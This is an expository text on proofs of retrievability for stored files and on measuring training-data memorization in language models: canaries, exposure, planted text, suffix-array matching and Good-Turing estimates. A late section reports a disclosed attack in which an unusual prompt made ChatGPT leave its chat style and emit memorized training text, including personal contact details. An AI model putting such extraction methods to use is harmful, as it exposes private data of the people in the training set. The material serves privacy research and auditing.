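The proofs of these theorems turn a program that solves 100 instances together too often into one that solves single instances more than 75% of the time. In storage, an instance is the task of giving the contents of one randomly chosen block. The server is the program that solves 100 at once, and the program for single instances becomes the main part of the extractor.

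Most of the older theorems could not be used to build an extractor, which has to be an algorithm that someone could actually run. They proved that the second program exists if it receives the right extra information, but gave no efficient way to find that information. Dodis and colleagues used a newer theorem by Impagliazzo and others, which gives an efficient way to produce a short list of programs. At least one of these programs gives the correct contents of nearly all the blocks, and the error-correcting code repairs the remaining errors.

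This allowed Dodis and colleagues to prove an optimized variant of the sentinel scheme secure without assuming block isolation. Like one of the variants that Juels and Kaliski sketch, it stores one tag per planned audit on the server. The tags cover only the planned audits, so the extractor must work with answers it can't check, and the proof therefore needs list decoding. The client can instead store the challenges and correct responses itself. Its storage then grows with the number of planned audits, but the scheme is secure even against a server with unlimited computing power.

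### Answers that combine blocks

In the basic scheme, the server has to return every requested block. With typical settings, it sends 80 blocks of 10 bytes, each with a 10-byte tag, for a total of 1,600 bytes. Shacham and Waters cut this to 20 bytes by having the server combine the blocks into one number and the tags into another. The extractor then receives only these combinations and has to work out the individual blocks from them.

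Two blocks are enough to show how this works. Treat them as unknown numbers, m₁ and m₂. The client chooses a random coefficient for each block, and the server multiplies each block by its coefficient and adds the results. (The real scheme does the arithmetic modulo a large prime, but the numbers here are small enough for this to make no difference.) Suppose the extractor sends the coefficients 1 and 2 and gets the answer 31, then sends 3 and 1 and gets 33:

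m₁ + 2m₂ = 31

3m₁ + m₂ = 33

Multiplying the first equation by three gives 3m₁ + 6m₂ = 93. Subtracting the second leaves 5m₂ = 60, so m₂ = 12 and m₁ = 7. A second challenge with coefficients 2 and 4 would not have helped, because the extractor could already get its answer, 62, by doubling the first answer. The extractor needs answers to independent challenges, meaning ones whose coefficients are not combinations of earlier ones.

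The extractor also has to know that the answers are correct. For block i, the client computes the tag

σᵢ = f(i) + α × mᵢ

where α is a secret number and f is a function that produces random-looking numbers from a secret key. Suppose α is 4, f(1) is 10 and f(2) is 20. The tags are then 38 and 68. For the coefficients 1 and 2, the server combines the tags in the same way as the blocks and returns 38 + 2 × 68 = 174. The client checks this against 4 × 31 + 10 + 2 × 20, which is also 174. If the server wanted to claim 32 instead of 31, it would have to raise the combined tag by α, which it doesn't know.

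For longer files, the extractor sends random challenges, discards answers that fail the check, and solves the resulting equations by elimination. It can stop once the equations determine enough blocks for the error-correcting code to rebuild the file. Shacham and Waters prove that this takes on the order of n / (ε − ω) challenges, where ε is again the server's pass rate and ω is approximately

1/B + ρ^l

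Here B is the number of possible values for each coefficient, ρ is the share of blocks that the error-correcting code needs, and l is the number of blocks in a challenge. If half the blocks are enough, each challenge covers 22 blocks and the coefficients are 22 bits long, then ω is about one in two million. These settings are therefore sufficient to recover the file from a server that passes one audit in a million.

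The term 1/B is there because extraction depends on the random coefficients. Suppose a scheme asked only for plain sums of blocks. Take a file of three unrelated blocks a, b and c, where each audit asks for the sum of two. A server could store only the two numbers a + c and b − c:

| Requested sum | Server's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | (a + c) + (b − c) = a + b | correct |
| a + c | a + c | correct |
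| b + c | b − c | wrong (unless c is 0) |

This server passes two thirds of its audits, but nobody can recover any of the three blocks from what it has stored, because the stored data fit any value of c, and a and b depend on c. With random coefficients, the server can answer correctly only if the coefficient of c equals the coefficient of a minus the coefficient of b, which has a probability of about 1/B, or 1 in 2^80 for 80-bit coefficients.

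Shacham and Waters used a larger version of this trick against a scheme very similar to Ateniese and colleagues' fast variant of provable data possession. With standard settings, a dishonest server could pass almost 9% of audits while using no more storage than an honest one. Ateniese and colleagues had claimed only that their variant proves possession of the sum of the requested blocks. The attack shows that this can be much less than possession of the blocks themselves.

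### Knowledge soundness and information soundness

Dodis and colleagues distinguish two guarantees by how long extraction may take. A scheme has knowledge soundness if an efficient extractor can recover the file from a server that passes audits. It has information soundness if any extractor can do so, however slow. Information soundness guarantees that the server still has all the information in the file, but recovering it may take too long to be practical. It still prevents a server from saving space by deleting part of the file and then passing audits.

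Suppose a server encrypts a long English text with a random 128-bit key and deletes the key. Almost certainly, only one key turns the encrypted version back into readable English, so the server still has all the information in the text. But if the cipher is good, the only known way to recover the text is to try up to 2^128 keys, which nobody can do. (A language model may similarly have memorized a text but give it such a low generation probability that nobody could extract it in practice.)

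An ordinary server with only this encrypted version would fail its audits, because it couldn't work out the requested blocks. But a server can pass most audits and still leave the extractor with an impractical decoding problem. Suppose each challenge selects a random half of the file's bits, and the server must report whether they contain an odd or even number of ones. The server answers 90% of challenges correctly, and its errors follow no recognizable pattern. With enough answers, only the real file matches about 90% of them, while any other file matches about half. A slow extractor can therefore find the real file by trying every possible file.

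Whether a fast extractor can find the file depends on which challenges it can send. If it can choose the bits freely, it sends two selections that differ in a single bit. When both answers are correct, comparing them reveals that bit. This happens for at least 80% of random pairs, so the extractor can repeat the comparison with different selections and take the majority result. But to keep challenges short, the client may send only a short random string, which the server expands into a selection. The extractor may then have no practical way to find two strings whose selections differ in just one bit. For long files, nobody knows an efficient way to recover the bits from random selections when some of the answers are wrong.

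Dodis and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to shorten the challenges in their schemes with limited audits. Their efficient decoder needs challenges with special properties, and they didn't know how to generate short challenges with those properties. They could prove knowledge soundness with long challenges, but only information soundness with short ones, unless they treated a hash function as perfectly random.

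## Random strings planted in training data

In the sentinel scheme, a client hides random blocks in a file and later asks for them back. Researchers can test a language model similarly, by hiding a random string in the training data and checking whether the model has memorized it. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, call such a string a canary, after the birds that coal miners used to warn them of gas.

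The first demonstration in "The Secret Sharer" used a model with about 600,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained the model on the result. When they prompted it with the sentence up to "078-", greedy decoding produced the rest of the number.

### Exposure

A sentence's probability alone is a poor measure of memorization. As Carlini and colleagues point out, any decent model of English gives "Mary had a little lamb" a higher probability than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second was in its training data. They therefore compare a canary's probability with those of the strings they could have planted in its place.

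The main example in "The Secret Sharer" (Carlini et al., 2019) uses a canary that consists of "The random number is" followed by nine random digits, so there are a billion possible strings. The researchers drew 281265017, planted the canary in the training data, trained the model, and computed the probability of every possible string. The canary ranked first and was about 15 times more probable than the second-ranked string, whose number, 281265117, differs by one digit.

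A canary's rank is its position in this list, with the most probable string first. Its exposure is

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank)

With a billion strings, the first term is about 29.9.

| Rank | Exposure in bits | Chance of ranking this high without memorization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 19.9 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 1 in 1,000 |
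| 500,000,000 | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |

Each extra bit of exposure halves the number of guesses needed by someone with access to the model. Guessing a nine-digit number without the model takes about 500 million attempts on average. If the canary has rank 1,000, someone who guesses in the model's ranked order reaches it on the thousandth attempt.

The last column follows from the random draw. If the canary had no influence on the model, it's equally likely to be anywhere in the list. This holds even if the model is biased towards, say, numbers that start with 1, because the researchers' draw doesn't depend on that bias. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) recommends canaries for this reason. To prove that a model trained on a real document, researchers have to guess which other documents could have been in its place. They avoid this guess with a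 canary because they choose the set of alternatives before planting it.

For longer strings, nobody can compute the whole list, but researchers can rank the canary against a random sample of alternatives. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) describes a version in which researchers draw canaries and "references" from the same set but insert only the canaries into the training data. With a sample of a million strings, researchers can't measure an exposure much above 20 bits, so Carlini and colleagues also fit a smooth curve to the sampled probabilities to estimate how many strings would rank above the canary. The resulting exposure estimate can be higher than the true maximum.

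### Recovering a canary

A canary can rank first without appearing in the model's output. In the nine-digit experiment, the canary starts with 2, but the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, so greedy decoding gets the first digit wrong. Trying every string is possible with nine digits, but Carlini and colleagues estimate that trying every 16-digit credit card number would take 4,100 years on one ordinary graphics processor.

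A faster search keeps a list of partial strings and always extends the most probable one. Suppose the canary is the two digits 28. For the first digit, the model gives 0 a probability of 0.5 and 2 a probability of 0.4, and the other eight digits share the remaining 0.1. After 0, all ten digits are equally likely. After 2, the digit 8 has a probability of 0.9.

1. The search extends 0 first, which produces ten complete strings with a probability of 0.05 each.
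2. The most probable entry on the list is now 2, at 0.4. Extending it produces 28, at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.
3. The most probable entry is now 28, which is complete, so the search stops.

The search doesn't need to extend the other eight first digits, because adding digits cannot raise a string's probability. The method adapts Dijkstra's algorithm for finding the shortest route through a network, using −log₂ of each token's probability as the length of a step. For a nine-digit canary that the researchers planted once, it took about 100,000 queries to the model instead of a billion.

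To check exposure against actual recovery, Carlini and colleagues trained models that had memorized a nine-digit canary to different degrees. They always recovered the canary when its exposure was above 33, and never when it was below 31. (The true maximum is about 30, so these figures must be estimates from the fitted curve.)

This is not a very independent check, because the search looks for the most probable string and so should succeed when the canary has rank 1 and fail otherwise. The experiment mainly confirms that the estimates identify canaries with rank 1 and that the search is fast enough to find them. A canary with lower exposure can still be at risk, because someone who could test guesses elsewhere, for example by trying passwords on a website, might find a list of 1,000 candidates sufficient.

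Carlini and colleagues also looked for secrets that occurred naturally in training data. They trained separate models on the emails of individual Enron employees and measured the exposure of ten social security and credit card numbers in those emails. Their search recovered three of the ten, including a social security number with an exposure of 32. It missed a credit card number with an exposure of 36 because there are far more possible card numbers.

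### What the early tests were for

Exposure was meant to help developers choose a training method. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests ways to finish sentences in emails, learned from the emails of millions of users. Carlini and colleagues planted random word sequences, called canaries, in its training data between one and 10,000 times. The canaries planted least often had negligible exposure, and even 10,000 copies among a billion sequences raised it to only 10. By their definition, an exposure of 10 means that the canary ranks in the top thousandth of possible phrases. They interpret it as making the canary 1,000 times more probable than another random phrase, but the rank doesn't show how much more probable it is.

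Standard techniques against overfitting did not prevent memorization in the small news model, but differentially private training did. This method limits how much any single record can change the model and adds random noise to the updates. It cut the estimated exposure of a canary from 31 to between 1.1 and 3.2, but made the model's predictions somewhat worse.

Differential privacy also provides a guarantee that doesn't depend on canaries, with its strength given by a number ε. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* explains that any test for training data can flag examples in the training data at most e^ε times as often as examples outside it. With ε = 1, a test that wrongly flags one unplanted string in 1,000 can correctly flag at most 2.7 planted ones in 1,000. The weakest settings in the 2018 experiments gave no meaningful guarantee, yet the measured exposure was low.

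Researchers still use exposure. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), for example, draws on it to audit models that predict people's movements.

### Planting ordinary text

More recent experiments plant realistic text in the training data of much larger models. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens of web text. They trained each of these four combinations twice, once with planted text added and once without. The planted text included passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, chats, and questions from standard tests of language models. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times (some smaller datasets used fewer levels). The copies totaled about 80 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller training set. They removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the planted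 text so that the repetition counts would be accurate.

The texts assigned to appear zero times serve as a comparison group. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen planted text has a lower loss than a randomly chosen withheld one, so 0.5 is chance level. A lower loss means that the model gives the text a higher probability per token.

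| Planted text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from little-read books | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Biographies | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Test questions | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

One copy makes hardly any difference, while 64 copies separate the two groups almost perfectly. Exact reproduction takes more copies than a measurable change in loss. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to lower its loss detectably, but Wei and colleagues found a difference in word-for-word continuations only with 16 or more. The same number of copies had a weaker effect in the larger training set.

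Each biography in Wei and colleagues' main set ends with a random identifier, which works much like a canary. The models could reproduce the identifier when the prompt contained the whole biography before it, but they produced a generic sentence when the prompt gave only the person's name. Wei and colleagues therefore describe their results as lower bounds on what the models have memorized.

Planted text can also test a defence against memorization. *Apertus* (2025) describes models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters whose developers planted book passages in the training data up to 128 times. They trained the models with Goldfish loss, which leaves selected tokens out of the training objective. The models' continuations overlapped with the real text no more for planted passages than for unplanted ones, regardless of the number of copies. This is good evidence that the models don't recite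 the passages when given a prefix, but it doesn't rule out other traces of them in the weights.

### How the setting changes a canary's exposure

A canary's exposure depends on more than the number of copies. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted canaries during fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on pairs of inputs and desired responses. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to classify questions from bank customers. Each canary linked a made-up customer name to a random four-digit code, which the model had to include in its response. With 10,000 possible codes, the maximum exposure is 13.3.

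In some runs, the input also contained the code. After 64 appearances per canary, the median exposure was still below 1.2, close to the 1 expected by chance. In other runs, the word "[redacted]" replaced the code in the input, and the median reached the maximum by 16 appearances. When the code was visible, the model had learned to copy it. If the researchers put a different code in the input, the model output the new one every time. A test that left the original code in the prompt would therefore have counted this copying as memorization.

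A canary's exposure also depends on the other canaries in the training data. When every canary in the bank experiment appeared four times, their median exposure was 3.36. When the training data also included more frequent canaries, those that appeared four times reached the maximum of 13.3. Schwarzschild and colleagues leave the cause open. In *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues had found little interference between different kinds of text. For instance, they checked whether planting test questions changed the results for biographies. They did not check whether one biography affected another, so the two findings are compatible.

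The evidence on timing is harder to reconcile. In *Hubble*, the final model did not memorize text that appeared only in the first quarter of training, and memorized text from the last quarter especially well. *Apertus* reports a possible opposite effect, in which the model memorized passages from the first 9 trillion tokens more strongly than those from the next 3 trillion. In the bank experiment, the result depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. With a constant rate, moving eight appearances of a canary from the first fifth of training to the last raised its median exposure from 3.68 to 13.29. With a falling rate, the same move lowered it from 8.76 to 1.32. But the *Hubble* models also trained with a falling rate, so the learning rate schedule can't fully explain the disagreement.

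### Canaries and sentinels

Sentinels and canaries are both chosen at random, so the probability of a lucky guess is known. A server that has deleted a 16-byte sentinel has a 1 in 2^128 chance of guessing it. A model that never trained on a nine-digit canary has a 1 in a billion chance of ranking it first. These probabilities correspond to the knowledge error in a proof of knowledge, and neither depends on how the server or the model works.

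A sentinel, however, is also evidence about the data around it. The server can't tell sentinels from encrypted data, so the sentinels are a fair sample of the file.

Canaries are not a fair sample of the training data. A model can predict much of ordinary prose from general knowledge of the language, but it can reduce its loss on a string of random digits only by memorizing them. Researchers also choose how often a canary appears, whereas some ordinary documents appear once and others, such as licences and famous quotations, appear thousands of times. A model could memorize all 1,000 of a researcher's canaries and very little else, or memorize none of them and still recite a popular poem. A developer could also filter random-looking strings out of the training data, and the model would then pass every canary test without memorizing any less prose. Similarly, a server that knew where the sentinels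 were could pass a proof of retrievability without keeping the rest of the file.

The storage client solves this problem by encrypting the file so that everything in it looks random, but a model can't learn English from encrypted text. Researchers can instead make canaries look more like the rest of the data. Carlini and colleagues suggested unusual canaries for estimating the worst case and more natural ones for the average case. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) compares canaries across this range, from 60 randomly chosen tokens to real Enron emails.

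Natural text usually has no known set of equally likely alternatives, but *Hubble* includes a compromise. Wei and colleagues took pairs of sentences with the same meaning, planted one sentence from each pair at random, and checked which one the model gave a higher probability. A model trained on neither would give the planted sentence the higher probability half the time, even if one version was more natural, because the choice of which to plant was random. One pair is weak evidence, but such a model would favour the planted sentence in all of 20 pairs only about once in a million tries. The models began to favour the planted sentences at around four copies in the training data. This result applies to ordinary sentences, but only to similar ones that appear about as often in a similar training run.

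## Prompting with and without the training data: GPT-Neo and ChatGPT

Researchers prompt the finished model and look for training text in its output to find which ordinary passages it has memorized, since planted text doesn't show this. The results depend heavily on whether the prompts come from the training data.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) defines memorization separately for prompting with and without the training data. In both definitions, X is the training set and Gen(p) is the model's output for a prompt p under a given decoding rule.

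- A text x from X is extractably memorized if someone without access to X can construct a prompt p such that Gen(p) = x.
- A text x is discoverably memorized if X contains a passage that consists of a prefix p followed by x, and Gen(p) = x.

Suppose the training set includes an email that ends with the sender's name and address. To test for discoverable memorization, a researcher prompts the model with the email up to the name and checks whether it produces the address. To test for extractable memorization, a researcher without access to the training set has to find a prompt that makes the model produce the address, perhaps by trying millions of random phrases.

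Researchers who measure extractable memorization can't use the training set X to write the prompts, but they still have to compare the outputs with it afterwards to count the matches.

The definition of extractable memorization doesn't limit the number of prompts or what they contain. Cooper and colleagues point out that even a prompt that contains the whole text and asks the model to repeat it would qualify. Their 2026 revision therefore also requires a realistic query budget and a comparison with text the model never saw.

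### From GPT-2 to the prefix test

These definitions have a connection to cryptography. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), a study of OpenAI's GPT-2, describes its definition as "loosely inspired by knowledge definitions in interactive proof systems". Under that definition, a model knows a string if, after some prefix, the string is the most likely continuation of its length. Finding the most likely long continuation takes too much computation, so the definition also allows an ordinary decoding rule such as greedy decoding. It requires only that a suitable prefix exist, whereas Bellare and Goldreich's definition of a proof of knowledge also requires an algorithm that finds the witness within a time limit.

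The GPT-2 study focused mainly on rare text. It calls a string k-eidetic memorized if it can be extracted from the model and appears in at most k training documents. If a model can complete a San Francisco address with the right zip code, that code probably appeared on many pages in the training data. Leaking a private person's phone number that appeared on only one page is more serious.

The researchers first generated 200,000 samples from GPT-2 and looked at the ones the model gave the highest probability. They found the text of a common software licence and the user guidelines of a streaming site, but also many false positives, mostly a single phrase repeated. They then varied the sampling, partly by starting from snippets of web pages. OpenAI had not released the training data, so they searched the web by hand to check whether the outputs appeared there. They confirmed about 600 memorized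 examples from a model trained on 40 gigabytes of text.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, started from the training data instead. They studied GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on The Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. They prompted the models with the start of a passage from The Pile and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 50 tokens exactly. The 2022 paper calls a continuation that passes this test "extractable with k tokens of context"; the 2023 term is "discoverably memorized".

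Testing all of The Pile would have taken one graphics processor more than 30 years, so Carlini and colleagues used samples of about 50,000 passages. They concluded that the largest model, with 6 billion parameters, had memorized at least 1% of The Pile.

A second sample deliberately included many long passages and passages that The Pile repeats often. On this sample, the 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of passages after a 50-token prefix and 65% after a 450-token prefix, so a text can fail the test with a short prefix and pass with a longer one. Some passages are also easy for a model to complete without having seen them. GPT-2, which was trained on different data, completed about 6% of the second sample, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

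### Checking billions of tokens

By 2022, researchers had confirmed 600 memorized texts without using training data as prompts, while the prefix test suggested that models memorize about 1% of their training sets. Nasr and colleagues considered two possible explanations for this gap. Prompts from the training data might produce far more memorized text than other prompts. Or other prompts might already have been producing large amounts of training text that researchers missed because they were checking outputs by hand.

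"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" runs an earlier extraction attack on models with public training sets. It samples hundreds of millions of random five-token snippets from 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, prompts the model with each snippet, and automatically searches the training set for the output.

An ordinary search would have been too slow for billions of tokens of output and training sets of up to trillions of tokens. Nasr and colleagues used a suffix array, an index that lists every ending of a text in alphabetical order. The endings of "banana", for example, are

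a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana

Any string that occurs in the text must be the start of one of these endings. To look up "nan", a program goes to the middle of the list, checks whether "nan" comes before or after that entry alphabetically, and discards the half that can't contain it. It repeats this until it reaches "nana", which starts with "nan". Each step halves the list, so searching a text of a trillion tokens takes only about 40 steps.

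They also had to decide how long a match must be to count, since short phrases recur in unrelated texts. They measured overlaps in news articles that were certainly newer than RedPajama, one of the largest public training sets. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens. To be safe, they counted only matches of at least twice that length, 50 tokens. They also excluded strings with little variety, such as lists of numbers and repeated spaces.

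Nasr and colleagues call the exact number "somewhat arbitrary", but the trends were similar at other thresholds. Cooper and colleagues now describe 50 tokens as the field's standard minimum and put it at about 37 words of readable text. Carlini and colleagues counted an average of 25 words per 50 tokens in The Pile, which also contains computer code. The news comparison shows that writers rarely produce the same 50 tokens by accident. It doesn't measure how often a language model would produce them by prediction alone, though short matches arise that way much more often than long ones.

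### How much the open models gave away

Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each of nine models, seven of which are shown in the table. GPT-Neo and Pythia were both trained on The Pile.

| Model | Parameters | Share of output copied from training data | Different 50-token strings found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 0.16% | 365,479 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 0.24% | 444,948 |
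| GPT-Neo | 6 billion | 0.22% | 591,475 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 0.45% | 811,384 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 0.55% | 1,281,172 |
| RedPajama | 3 billion | 0.77% | 1,596,928 |
| RedPajama | 7 billion | 1.44% | 2,899,995 |

The share of copied output can be misleading, since a model that kept producing the same licence would score high while revealing very little of its training data. Counting different strings avoids this problem, but one copied passage can contain many overlapping strings. A 60-token passage, for instance, contains 11 strings of 50 tokens. For the largest GPT-Neo model, 0.22% of a billion tokens is 2.2 million tokens. That is enough for only 44,000 separate 50-token strings, so the 591,475 strings counted must overlap.

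Even allowing for this, the results far exceed the 600 examples from GPT-2. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the second explanation is mostly right. Simple prompts had been bringing out plenty of training text all along, but earlier researchers had no practical way to recognize it.

### Estimating what further queries would find

Generating a billion tokens was far from enough to extract everything these models had memorized. The number of different memorized strings kept growing almost in proportion to the output even after several hundred billion tokens. A small sample can also rank models wrongly. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model at first produced more memorized strings than the largest GPT-Neo model, but then it began to repeat the same ones, and GPT-Neo overtook it.

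Nasr and colleagues therefore wanted to estimate how many strings a model would reveal if someone could query it forever. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. In the mark-and-recapture method, they catch and mark N fish, release them, and later catch K fish, of which L turn out to have marks. If the marked fish have mixed evenly with the rest, the lake contains about

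N × K / L

fish. This assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch. Memorized strings are not equally easy to get from a model, and Nasr and colleagues found that the method seriously undercounts them.

Suppose, for example, that a model has memorized 1,000 texts, of which it outputs 100 very often and 900 very rarely. A first round of queries finds all 100 common texts and 10 rare ones, so N = 110. A second round finds the 100 common texts again and 10 other rare ones, so K = 110 and L = 100. The estimate is 110 × 110 / 100 = 121, about an eighth of the true number. Fish might mix better if ecologists waited longer between samples, but waiting doesn't change how likely a model is to output each text.

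Good-Turing estimation doesn't assume equal probabilities. It uses the number of times each text has appeared so far to predict whether the next one will be new. In its simplest form, the probability of a new text is

(number of texts seen exactly once) / (total number of texts drawn, counting repeats)

Suppose the two rounds in the example produced 1,000 pieces of memorized text, with the 20 rare texts appearing once each and the common ones many times. The estimated probability that the next piece is new is 20/1,000, or 2%. This is about right, since rare texts make up roughly 2% of the output and nearly all of them are still unseen. The method therefore predicts that further queries will keep finding new texts, whereas mark-and-recapture suggests that only one is left.

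To look further ahead, Nasr and colleagues applied the estimate repeatedly, each time simulating the next piece of memorized output and updating the counts as if it had appeared. This method gave higher estimates than three other methods from ecology, but its estimates were still too low when the initial sample was small. From a billion tokens, it predicted about 3.6 million different memorized strings for the largest GPT-Neo model. After generating 500 times as much output, Nasr and colleagues had found more than 30 million.

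### What each test missed in GPT-Neo

Carlini and colleagues published the results of their prefix test on the largest GPT-Neo model. Nasr and colleagues later checked which of the texts from that test also appeared in the several hundred billion tokens they had generated without using the training data. The table covers 16,647 texts.

| | Found by the prefix test | Not found by the prefix test |
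|---|---|---|
| **Found without the training data** | 1,799 | 618 |
| **Not found without the training data** | 3,211 | 11,019 |

The prefix test found 1,799 + 3,211 = 5,010 texts, or 30% of the total. This is much more than 1% of The Pile, probably because the texts came from a sample with many repeated passages, which models memorize more often. The queries without training data found 1,799 + 618 = 2,417 texts, or 14.5%.

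Nasr and colleagues report that their queries recovered 35% of the discoverably memorized texts. This is 1,799 out of 5,010, or 35.9% to be exact. They also report that the queries uncovered another 11% of memorized texts that the prefix test had missed. Here the denominator is the number of texts that at least one method found:

618 / (1,799 + 618 + 3,211) = 618 / 5,628 ≈ 11%

The 618 texts look more significant as a share of the 2,417 that the queries found, because they show that the prefix test missed about a quarter of the texts that people could get out of the model without the training data.

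This is a problem for the usual description of discoverable memorization as an upper bound on what an attacker could extract, which Nasr and colleagues use and Satvaty and colleagues repeat in their survey. The description assumes that someone with the true prefix should do at least as well as someone without it. But the prefix test allows only one prompt and one greedy continuation for each text, while with the other method the text could appear anywhere in hundreds of billions of generated tokens. Nasr and colleagues suspect that greedy decoding explains the 618 misses, since it never produces some texts that random sampling often would.

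The prefix test also gives only a lower bound on what the model has memorized, if we exclude texts that it could complete by prediction alone. A longer prefix or a different decoding rule would find more memorized text. A complete test would have to use every possible passage in the training set, which Satvaty and colleagues call computationally intractable.

The 2,417 texts found without training data are better described as a lower bound, because more queries can only add to them. The number depends on the researchers' prompts, budget and ability to check the output. The 600 examples from GPT-2 were also a lower bound, and their number mainly reflected how many outputs people could check by hand.

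The two methods can serve as the two catches in the mark-and-recapture formula, although Nasr and colleagues don't use them this way. With 5,010 texts in one catch, 2,417 in the other and 1,799 in both, the formula gives about 6,700 memorized texts. At least one method found 5,628 of these, so about 1,100 of the 11,019 texts in the last cell would be memorized too. The true number is probably higher. Nasr and colleagues found that both methods work better on texts with many copies in The Pile, and the formula underestimates the total when the same texts are more likely to appear in both catches.

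### ChatGPT in 2023

The usual tests missed almost all of the training data that ChatGPT had memorized. Nasr and colleagues studied gpt-3.5-turbo, the version that OpenAI offered to programmers in 2023. OpenAI had first trained this model to continue text, then to hold conversations and refuse some requests, which made both kinds of test harder. A chat model treats a prompt as a message and replies to it, so users can't make it simply continue a passage. It may also refuse when they ask it to.

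OpenAI had not published the training data, so Nasr and colleagues compared the output with four large public training sets. They combined these into 9 terabytes of text and built a suffix array of 45 terabytes. They counted output as memorized if it matched a passage of 50 tokens or more in this collection. Building the index and running all the searches took three weeks on a single large machine.

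Nasr and colleagues first asked ChatGPT to repeat short random snippets and continue them. Only 0.02% of the tokens in its output belonged to matching strings. The figure was 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that behaves less like a chatbot. They write that ChatGPT seemed 50 times more private than any earlier model. This roughly holds for the instruct model, which copied about 43 times as much. But in their own results, a small model called OPT had a rate of 0.031%, only about one and a half times ChatGPT's.

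They then found an unusual type of prompt that made the chatbot drop its conversational style and produce text like that of a model without the extra training. Most of this text was nonsense, but some came straight from the training data. The share of ChatGPT's output tokens that came from training text rose 150-fold, from 0.02% to about 3%, more than three times the instruct model's rate.

Nasr and colleagues spent $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 different training texts, the longest over 4,000 characters. The texts included poems, passages from novels, computer code and people's contact details. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, about 17% contained some that the model had memorized. They also recovered web addresses with random components and a bitcoin address, which are especially strong evidence of memorization because, like canaries, they are almost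 impossible to guess.

Nasr and colleagues searched the web by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs and found 150 of them, while their 9-terabyte text collection contained only 70. An attacker without such a collection would have to tell real training text from invented text without the kind of short hash that lets a storage client recognize its own file. Nasr and colleagues tried a score from the GPT-2 study that compares how predictable a text is to the model with how well an ordinary compression program can shrink it. At the score's best settings, web searches confirmed more than 30% of the outputs it selected.

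Estimates of ChatGPT's total memorization are much less certain. Good-Turing estimation gave at least 1.5 million different 50-token strings, but Nasr and colleagues warn against relying on this number because they had far too little data. For GPT-Neo, the method became accurate only after about 500 million memorized examples. They think ChatGPT more likely memorized hundreds of millions of strings, or about a gigabyte of text. This assumes that the rate of new strings would fall for ChatGPT roughly as it did for GPT-Neo, which they could not check.

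Nasr and colleagues also used the recovered texts to try the prefix test on ChatGPT. They took the 1,000 longest texts, prompted the model with all but the last 50 tokens of each, and compared its answer with the true ending. ChatGPT produced the exact ending in only 3.5% of cases and came within about five tokens of it in another 4%. ChatGPT had already output all of these texts, so a developer who relied on the prefix test would have missed more than 90% of them.

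The instruct model completed 75% of the same texts exactly. Nasr and colleagues infer that both models had memorized them during their original training, and that later training had changed how ChatGPT responds without removing the texts from its weights. Testing the original model might therefore have revealed the memorization, but OpenAI had not released that model. All 1,000 texts came from ChatGPT's output, so the 75% doesn't estimate how much the instruct model memorized overall.

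These measurements describe one model from 2023, and the prompt did not work on any other commercial model that Nasr and colleagues tested. They reported the flaw to OpenAI in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. The peer-reviewed version of the work, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), recovered thousands of training examples with two attacks. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) found that copyrighted training text was still at risk of extraction despite newer safeguards.

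### Models that don't write from left to right

The prefix test assumes that a model writes from left to right. Diffusion language models start from a text with blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order and often several at a time. A test of these models therefore doesn't have to show them the beginning of a passage and check whether they recover the ending.

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, extend discoverable memorization to these models. The tester may blank out any set of tokens in a training text. The text counts as discoverable if the model has at least a chosen probability of restoring all the missing tokens exactly in at least one of n tries. The ordinary prefix test is the special case in which the blanks are the end of the text and the model fills them one at a time from left to right.

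The number of steps matters because a model that fills several blanks at once chooses each word independently of the others. Suppose a training text contains "She moved to San Francisco", the tester blanks out the last two words, and the model gives "San Francisco" and "Los Angeles" equal probability. If it fills both blanks in one step, it gets each word right half the time but both right only a quarter of the time, and it may write "San Angeles". If it fills the blanks one at a time, from left to right, it writes "San" half the time and then almost always "Francisco", so it gets both words right about half the time.

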